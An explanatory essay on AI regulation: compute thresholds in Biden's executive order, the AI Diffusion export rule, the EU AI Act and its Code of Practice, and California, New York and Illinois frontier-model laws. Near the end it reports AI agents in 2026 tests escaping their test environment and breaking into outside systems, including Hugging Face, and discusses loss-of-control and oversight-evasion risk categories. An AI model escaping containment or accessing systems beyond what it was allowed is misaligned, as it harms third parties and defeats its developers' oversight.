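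Read literally, this is partly a case for more capable AI. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) suggests a practical explanation, that a survey under the Defense Production Act needs a national security rationale. The department's press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), instead stressed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or making it easier for non-experts to develop weapons. The questions that companies had to answer are probably the best guide to the purpose of the requirements, and they fit both aims.

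### The thresholds and how to calculate them

The order used training compute as a provisional trigger for its reporting duty, which applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order did not explain the difference, but a specialised model could presumably help someone design a pathogen without having any general knowledge. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by changing the type of arithmetic.

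A standard method estimates a model's training compute from its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on.

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

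Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is well below the US threshold of 10^26, but almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 for its most powerful category of models. To reach the US threshold with a model of the same size, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens.

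The lower threshold covers much smaller projects. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of genetic sequence would take about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. The developer would have to report that model, but not an equally large one trained on ordinary text.

The order required the Commerce Department to replace these figures with its own technical conditions and update them regularly. In its 2024 proposal, the department kept 10^26 for general models and planned a separate survey for biological models.

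### What the government collected

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* confirms that major developers and providers of computing power responded. By October 2024, according to the White House, companies had told the department about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned.

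The public does not know what those reports contained, because the Defense Production Act keeps them confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Probably few finished models were above the threshold. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) said the reporting duty applied to "systems more advanced than any that exist today". In September 2024 the Commerce Department believed that the threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models or clusters. Much of what officials received was therefore probably about plans and hardware.

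Under the proposed permanent rule, a company above either threshold would have had to notify the department every quarter of its plans for the next six months. Officials would then have sent it questions, which it would have had 30 days to answer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the department had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. The department estimated that reporting would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. This was a small burden for companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on computing, although some may have worried more about handing over their secrets.

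The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. The department had drafted the rule by January 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

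President Trump revoked both halves of Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, when the permanent reporting rule was still a proposal. A second Trump order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Regulations that agencies had already completed under other laws did not lapse automatically. Caputo noted in 2025 that many of the rules Biden's order had called for were still in place while agencies decided whether to rescind them.

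### The AI Diffusion rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before the revocation, the Biden administration issued a much stronger capability rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It expanded export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, placed such controls on the weights of some AI models.

The rule created a new entry on the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A closed-weight model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad unless an exception applied. The danger was that someone with a copy could run the model without the developer's safeguards or supervision. Customers abroad could still have used the model over the internet, since the weights would have stayed on the company's servers. Models with published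 weights were exempt, and a licence would have done little to restrict access to them.

For chips, the rule divided countries into three groups. According to Caputo, close allies faced no limits, most other countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips unless buyers met demanding security requirements, and adversaries could effectively import none. The official summary in the Federal Register cites national security and foreign policy as the reasons. Like the Cold War controls on fast computers, the rule mainly limited who could have the technology, and a company could still build and sell the same model at home.

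The rule required a licence, which is two steps above a reporting duty on the scale of restrictions, but it never restricted a developer in practice. It took effect at once, though companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to prepare, on the grounds that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials.

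Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The bureau argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. These objections concern the rule's economic and diplomatic effects, mostly as it applied to chips, and do not show that the new administration thought powerful models were safe to export.

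### Whether compute is a good stand-in for capability

Both the reporting duty and the control on weights depended on a threshold of 10^26 operations, which California later adopted in state law. There are good practical reasons to use compute. A developer can calculate it before training begins, which can give the government early warning. Caputo, a critic of these thresholds, acknowledges that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can find out who is preparing one. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that roughly predict how a model's performance will improve as its compute and data increase. A high threshold also spares small companies and ordinary users.

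But developers can make a model more capable without using more training compute, for example by finding better algorithms. Suppose that improved methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. In three years, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold, could match one that needs 10^26 today. It would be just as dangerous, but its developer would not have to report it.

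Another way is to let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo argues that this breaks the link between scale and capability that the thresholds depend on. If a company gives the same model a hundred times as much computing power for each hard problem, the model may solve problems it used to fail, while its training compute stays the same. The threshold regimes compared in *Beyond Training* all leave this gap. The Commerce Department's proposal would have closed part of it by defining training to include the later stages in which developers refine a model. That would have counted the compute used to teach a model to reason, but not the compute the model then used when reasoning.

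Caputo also expected developers to turn increasingly to such methods because they were running out of text. He cited an estimate that the world's total stock of text was 300 trillion tokens, while leading models were using about 15 trillion, and reported that several companies had been disappointed by their latest large training runs. He acknowledged that other researchers disagreed. His objection to the thresholds doesn't depend on who was right, because a threshold can miss dangerous models even if larger training runs keep producing better ones.

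The 10^26 threshold could also miss small specialised models. The order set a lower threshold for biological models, apparently for this reason, but not for models trained mainly to find flaws in software, although it listed cyberattacks among the dangers. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's skill for much less compute.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter, meant to pick out models that deserve a closer look but aren't necessarily dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took roughly this position in 2025, favouring training compute over other measures of cost but recommending that lawmakers combine it with other kinds of evidence. The Commerce Department's proposal would also have worked this way. Developers who crossed the threshold would have had to notify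 the department, which would then have sent them questions. If a large model was harmless, its developer would have spent some time on paperwork.

This is a good reply to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models. It is much less convincing about the dangerous models they miss, because a model below the threshold never gets a closer look. Officials could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but they would then catch more and more ordinary models as computing power gets cheaper. The Commerce Department expected its updates to limit how many companies the duty covered, which suggests it was more likely to raise the threshold. Officials raised the old limits on computer exports for a similar reason, but they had less cause to worry that a slow computer would suddenly become as useful as a fast one.

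Governments could instead test for the dangerous capability itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, calls for a classified benchmarking process that would determine which models the order covers based on their cyber capabilities. Such a test could identify a small model that is unusually good at cyberattacks, but only after someone has built it and let the government examine it.

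## The EU AI Act's separate rules for risky uses and powerful models

The European Union also uses training compute as a sign of dangerous capability. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. Like that order, the Act deals with powerful models and unfair decisions separately, but it is a statute and binds companies on both. Lawmakers added the rules on powerful models about two years after the rules on decisions.

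### How general-purpose models entered the Act

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it classed AI systems by their intended use, regardless of how powerful the underlying model was. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposing strict duties on a list of high-risk uses, which included screening job applicants but not filtering spam.

This approach suits a product with one purpose. A general-purpose model can write poems for one customer and rank job applicants for another, and its developer may not know how each customer uses it. The proposal did not mention such models. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the talks among member states, suggested leaving them outside the law unless someone put them to a regulated use. In May 2022 France, the next chair, proposed giving their developers some of the high-risk duties. The member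 states agreed on a version of this in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their version covered general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to work out the details.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version went further and would have put duties on every developer of a "foundation model", whatever the model's eventual use. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data for bias and register their models.

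The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had been asking lawmakers to cover general-purpose AI since 2021. In April 2023 a group of researchers that included Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, made the same request, mainly because they worried that developers would build harmful flaws into a model and leave their customers responsible for the results. Support for regulating the models therefore came partly from people worried about bias.

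The large American developers resisted. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, and Google and Microsoft also wanted the duties to fall mainly on companies that put a model to a risky use. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The start-ups Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied against strict rules. The three governments argued that the risk lay in how people applied the technology, and they didn't want European companies to fall further behind.

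Regulating AI by its use works well for hiring, where the employer is a known company that a regulator can inspect. But a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen will not register that as a high-risk use, so a government that wants to prevent it has to regulate the model's developer.

In December 2023, negotiators agreed to give all developers of general-purpose models fairly light duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Only developers of the most capable models would have heavier duties. The EU adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on August 1, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

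### The duties for high-risk uses

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. One consists of AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The other is a list of uses, among them:

- choosing, promoting or dismissing workers
- deciding who gets into a school or university
- judging whether a person is creditworthy
- deciding who is eligible for public benefits
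- some police work, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will commit a crime

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It must use relevant and sufficiently representative training data and check them for biases. The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and a person must be able to oversee it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that delayed these duties, describes them as addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. Apart from vulnerability to attack, these are all ways a system can work badly or leave people unable to tell whether it has.

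Suppose a software company sells a tool that compares applicants' CVs with those of an employer's past hires and lists the five best candidates. The company first has to decide whether the tool is high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes such a tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override its ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. New York City's law is narrower, since it covers a score only if the employer gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it decide the outcome.

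A tool that only organised the same CVs in a searchable database, or only scheduled the interviews, would be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. Ropes & Gray's *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted* advises that workplace tools that draft job adverts and annual reviews are generally not high-risk. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* warns that the rules may apply even to an American company if it uses an AI tool to assess candidates in the EU.

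Our vendor's tool ranks people, so the duties apply. The vendor must examine the records of past hires. If the employer has mostly hired men, the vendor must check whether the tool has learned to rank men higher and take steps to correct this. Checking for bias against disabled people or ethnic minorities is harder, because EU data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on health or ethnicity. The Act makes an exception where the data are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. The Omnibus extends this exception to employers who use high-risk systems, and to other AI systems and models.

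The vendor must also state the tool's accuracy in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum score, so a vendor needs technical standards to know how to measure accuracy and how much is appropriate. The tool's design must let a recruiter understand a ranking and disregard it. The Act mentions the danger that people will rely too much on a machine's output. Before selling the tool, the vendor has to document it, check that it meets the requirements and enter it in an EU database, but does not need an outside inspector's approval.

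The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and assign a competent person to oversee it. An applicant rejected on the basis of the ranking can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played.

These rules would probably have exposed the problem at St George's medical school, because Franglen built his program from records that contained the biased grades. The rules stay the same if the vendor replaces its model with a much more powerful one. A perfectly accurate and fair tool would still need documents and an overseer, but the vendor would have nothing to correct.

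### How the Act identifies powerful models

The heavier duties for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Recital 111 explains as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. This standard rises as the leading models improve.

The Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold, or after it becomes known that it will.

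The developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification by showing that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Commission guidelines require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a company might spend 2 × 10^25 operations on an inefficient training method and end up with a model that scores far below its leading rivals in science, coding and reasoning. It could submit those scores, but the model would stay in the category and carry the extra duties unless the Commission found them convincing.

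The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. After six months, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons. Designation can cover small but dangerous models that a compute threshold misses, though only if someone notices them. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies, because it gives officials with limited resources a definite cutoff.

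Besides capability, the criteria for designation include a model's number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A flaw in a widely used model can affect millions of people even if the model is mediocre. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach.

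For models that enter the category because of their capabilities, this is a capability rule. Better accuracy or fairness would not take a leading model out of it, and a model that falls well short of the leaders can avoid it. Article 55 requires the developer to:

1. evaluate the model, including by red-teaming it
2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
3. document serious incidents and report them without undue delay
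4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

These rules are binding safeguards, which fall between voluntary commitments and prohibitions. They go further than the reports that Biden's order required, because developers must reduce the risks as well as describe them. But developers do not need permission to release a model.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

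The phrase "assess and mitigate" is general, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety and security chapter that is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

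CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess. The classification in the second column follows the definitions used for other rules above.

| Risk | Main concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Misuse | A model helps an untrained person make a pathogen |
| Cyber offence | Misuse | A criminal uses a model to find and exploit software flaws |
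| Harmful manipulation | Misuse | A campaign uses a model to deceive large numbers of voters |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | A model evades oversight and its developer can't stop it |

Cyber offence can also involve a loss of control, if a model attacks someone it wasn't told to attack. This happened during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

For each risk, a signatory estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that companies are expected to do this for each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. The company itself judges what is acceptable, at least at first, so the process resembles the industry's voluntary safety frameworks more than a government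 test. Unlike with those frameworks, though, the Commission can fine a developer whose safeguards fall short of the Act's requirements.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a deadline of two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

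### Where the two sets of rules overlap

Bias appears in the rules on powerful models, although it is not one of the four risks. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and the harms it lists include negative effects on fundamental rights. Recital 110 mentions harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The Code also requires developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to fundamental rights.

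The duties cover harms from bias as well as from capability, so a developer may have to test a frontier model for discrimination. Bias matters here because a flaw in a leading model can spread to thousands of products. But a model enters the category because of its capability, or sometimes its reach, so a badly biased model with modest abilities and few users would stay out of it.

The two tracks can also apply to one product. Suppose the CV-screening vendor builds its tool on another company's frontier model. The model's developer has to check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, while the vendor has to check whether the tool ranks women fairly. The developer may never have tested that for this job and this employer. If the vendor can't inspect the model's training data, it will depend on its own tests of the tool and on the documents that the developer must give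 to companies building on its model.

Supervision follows this division only in part. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. But under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally also supervises a system if the same company or corporate group made both it and the model it uses. So the AI Office would usually supervise a hiring tool made by the model's developer, while a national authority would supervise an identical tool from an unrelated vendor.

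Caputo raises a different problem with the division. The Act's heavier duties refer to "models", but agents and other systems built from models may be becoming the greater source of risk. An ordinary model might become dangerous once someone connects it to the right software tools. Caputo notes that the draft Code was trying to fill this gap.

The Omnibus added a ban that fits neither track. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not sell AI systems intended to produce sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It targets misuse, because the software does what its user asks. For images of adults, it applies only to realistic depictions, so a crude program that could draw only cartoons would be lawful, while one capable of realistic images might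 not be. In that respect the ban resembles a capability rule, even though such software can be far less capable than the most advanced models. According to the recitals, companies may still develop the technical ability to generate images.

### Why the high-risk duties are late

The EU had always planned to start the rules for models first, and the Omnibus widened the gap.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
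|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, less than seven weeks before the duties for hiring tools were due to begin. According to the recitals, the technical standards that companies needed and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late, and starting on time would have raised costs by more than the original date could justify. The recitals do not claim that bias or error had become less important, and they describe the changes as simplifying the law without reducing protection.

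That last claim is hard to accept, since an applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 will lack the protection they would have had under the original timetable. Digital rights groups opposed the Omnibus as a retreat from the Act. But the practical reasons for the delay are also credible. A vendor that must make its tool appropriately accurate can reasonably ask how to measure accuracy, and the standards that should have specified this were still not ready in June 2026.

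The delay to the high-risk rules is only weak evidence that the EU worries more about powerful models than about unfair decisions, because the rules for models were easier to start. They concern relatively few companies and one central regulator, and the Code was ready in 2025. The high-risk rules require authorities in 27 countries and standards for products as different as lifts and exam-marking software.

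Some hiring tools may be exempt from the duties for much longer. A vendor that lawfully sells the first copy of its tool before December 2, 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This gives vendors a reason to delay major improvements, possibly including ones that would make their tools fairer. Developers of general-purpose models have no such permanent exemption, and those whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

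### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. Stan (2026) reported this in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* the day after these powers took effect. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

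Most of the requests seem to have had little to do with dangerous capabilities. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered copyright and transparency. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, according to the news site Arab48.

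The security questions followed a series of accidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent undergoing an isolated test of its hacking skills found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked both for more information. The Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty by then.

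Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has described the concern in terms of capability. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she says that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous, though she suspects that some such warnings are advertising. She sees the present risks mainly in cybersecurity, but warns that people could later use powerful models to develop biological weapons, or that terrorists could obtain such models.

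It is unclear whether the Act covers the July attack. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and specialists whom Hardwareluxx mentions think the exemption applies here. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. There is some support for both views in the text. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that arise from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research and development before marketing them. If the specialists are right, a model that a company tests but never releases could fall outside these duties however capable it is.

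## US state laws on frontier models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of powerful models to reduce the risks, but they don't need permission to release them. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made some releases illegal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted since are weaker.

### What SB 1047 would have required

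The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which were models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, if the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if that cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation. A model that was cheap to train would therefore have stayed outside the bill, however capable it was.

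Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, wanted to prevent "critical harms", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it

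Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control. It would also have had to write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. From 2026, it would have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

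Under the strictest provision, a developer could not release a model, or use it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. If tests had shown that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that users could easily get past its refusals, releasing it would probably have been illegal until the developer had better safeguards.

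Under the bill, developers would have judged the risk themselves and released models without an official's approval, so it did not create a licence. The state attorney general could have sued a developer that judged the risk badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains that developers could have been liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, put the maximum penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

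### The arguments over the bill and the veto

Supporters of California's SB 1047 argued that it offered workable safety rules while Congress had stalled, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened with a statement in which current and former employees of leading AI companies warned of risks ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Only risks like loss of control were a reason for the bill. Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

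Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, partly because they thought it might hamper innovation. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher with her own start-up, made a similar argument in an opinion piece for Fortune (2024).

The bill was particularly awkward for companies that publish their models' weights, as Meta did. They would have had to assess what could happen if someone removed a model's safeguards, and publishing a model that was safe only with its safeguards on might have been illegal. Critics saw this as a threat to open research. A supporter could reply that publication is the riskiest kind of release, since the developer can't take the weights back. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so these companies would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

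Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned whether a model's cost and the number of computations should determine which models a state regulates. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" (quoted in Digital Trends, *California governor vetoes AI safety bill*).

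Newsom also objected that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk environment, and that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic functions. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill did not restrict functions, and that its only test was whether a model was safe to release, after which customers could use it for anything.

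Newsom's two objections would justify different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state needs a better measure of capability than size, and perhaps a wider law. If the danger depends on the setting, the state should regulate uses, as Colorado had tried to do that year with hiring and lending. But rules on uses, like the EU's, do little to stop someone from designing a pathogen, so they would not solve the problem of dangerous small models that Newsom raised in his first objection.

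### What SB 53 requires

Newsom asked Li and other experts to advise on new rules, and their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in 2025. He signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on September 29 that year, a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

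The reason for the law is unusually clear. The legislature's findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) express concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", through both malicious uses and malfunctions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

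1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out most of what bias and error rules cover. If a model gave thousands of patients bad medical advice in separate conversations, the harm would not qualify, because there would be no single incident and bad advice is not on the list. The definition also leaves out some misuse. A criminal who directs a cyberattack step by step with a model's help provides human oversight, so the attack would not seem to qualify under the second item. SB 1047 would have covered that attack if the model gave precise instructions and the damage was great enough.

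A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up below that threshold that trained an equally capable model would have to publish basic information about it and report incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

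A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the weights and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also deal with models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

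SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or what safeguards are sufficient. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model able to help novices make biological weapons until outside experts have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. Releasing such a model without that test would violate SB 53. But the developer could change the framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

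Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
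- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most of these categories require somebody to have been hurt. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, only the deception category might have applied. Even that would be arguable, because the category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, and the break-in began in a test of hacking skills.

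SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover legal fees.

BillTrack50, a legislation database, lists the maximum civil penalty as $1 million. Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer earns that much in less than a day.

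### What California dropped

SB 1047 and SB 53 have the same author and compute threshold, and both address catastrophic risk, but SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain what they are doing. The 72-hour deadline for SB 1047 in this table comes from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Illegal if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
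| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down its model | No such duty |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Large cloud providers | Had to check customers who could train a covered model | No such duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the definition of a covered model. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, SB 53 requires the department to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. The legislature would then decide whether to make any changes.

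SB 53 also prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. San Francisco could ban its own departments from using facial recognition, but it can't regulate how the AI companies based there manage those risks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version prohibited a developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and replaced much of the text with wording from SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It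 also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions and requirements of the three state laws nearly identical. According to Carahsoft, a technology reseller, the Illinois law has the same 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's. Wilson Sonsini notes that neither law lets private citizens sue a developer for violating it.

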